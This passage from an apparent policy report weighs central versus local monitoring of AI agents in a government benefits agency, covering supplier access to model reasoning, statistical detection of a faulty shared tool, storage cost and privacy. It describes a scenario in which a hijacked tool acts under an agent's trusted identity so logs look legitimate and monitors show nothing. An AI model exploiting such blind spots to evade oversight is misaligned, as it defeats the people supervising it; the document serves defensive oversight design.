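Suppliers may resist some of these terms. A company that treats its model's reasoning as a trade secret is unlikely to hand it over in full, and if the reviewer runs on the company's own servers, the agency has to trust the company to report the reviewer's verdicts accurately. A 24-hour deadline will produce some false reports, because the supplier will not have time to rule out harmless explanations. A small agency has little power to negotiate, so it would make sense for a government to agree standard terms for all its agencies.

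### The argument over central monitoring

The Australian Government and the Five Eyes paper both favour a combined view of an organisation's agents. According to the Five Eyes paper, local logs rarely give full visibility, and fragmented logs make it hard to trace a bad decision that passed through several agents.

Central monitoring can also detect a fault that is too weak to notice in any single agent's log. Suppose an agency runs five agents, and each contacts an unknown outside address about once a day. A faulty tool that they all share raises this to four times a day. If the contacts are independent, a normal agent will make four or more in a day about once every 53 days, so each agent's log looks only slightly unusual. But the five agents together now make 20 contacts a day instead of the usual five, and a total that high would occur by chance less than once in two million days.

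Cost is one objection. The Five Eyes document acknowledges that long reasoning chains produce very large logs, much of them repetitive. At the benefits agency, however, storage would be a minor expense. Even if each of the million daily steps produced 20 kilobytes of text, six months of logs would take up 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Reviewing sessions and investigating alarms would cost far more, which supports Srikumar and Nguyen's argument for concentrating monitoring where the risk is highest.

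The privacy objection is stronger. The Australian Government's warning about excessive data applies to the control tower it recommends if the tower collects the full text of every session. According to the Five Eyes paper, agentic systems already attract attackers because they hold so much sensitive information in one place. A central store of letters from several agents would be an even better target, and if the same system could stop every agent, an intruder could also shut down the service.

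Central monitoring can also create false assurance. In a Five Eyes scenario about procurement, an attacker takes over a tool that an agent uses and inherits the agent's broad permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, and the logs look legitimate because they record every action under a trusted identity. A central monitoring system could show the agent as healthy throughout. The NCSC therefore recommends limiting what an agent can reach, for instance by blocking all network connections except those it needs.

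The objections are mostly to collecting all the data in one place, but a control tower does not need all of it. Each system could keep its own letters and reasoning, and send the tower only alarms, daily totals and tool calls with coded claimant numbers. Those records would be enough to find the faulty tool shared by five agents, but they would not reveal a draft that contains a former partner's address, so the reviewer that reads drafts would have to run where the letters are stored.
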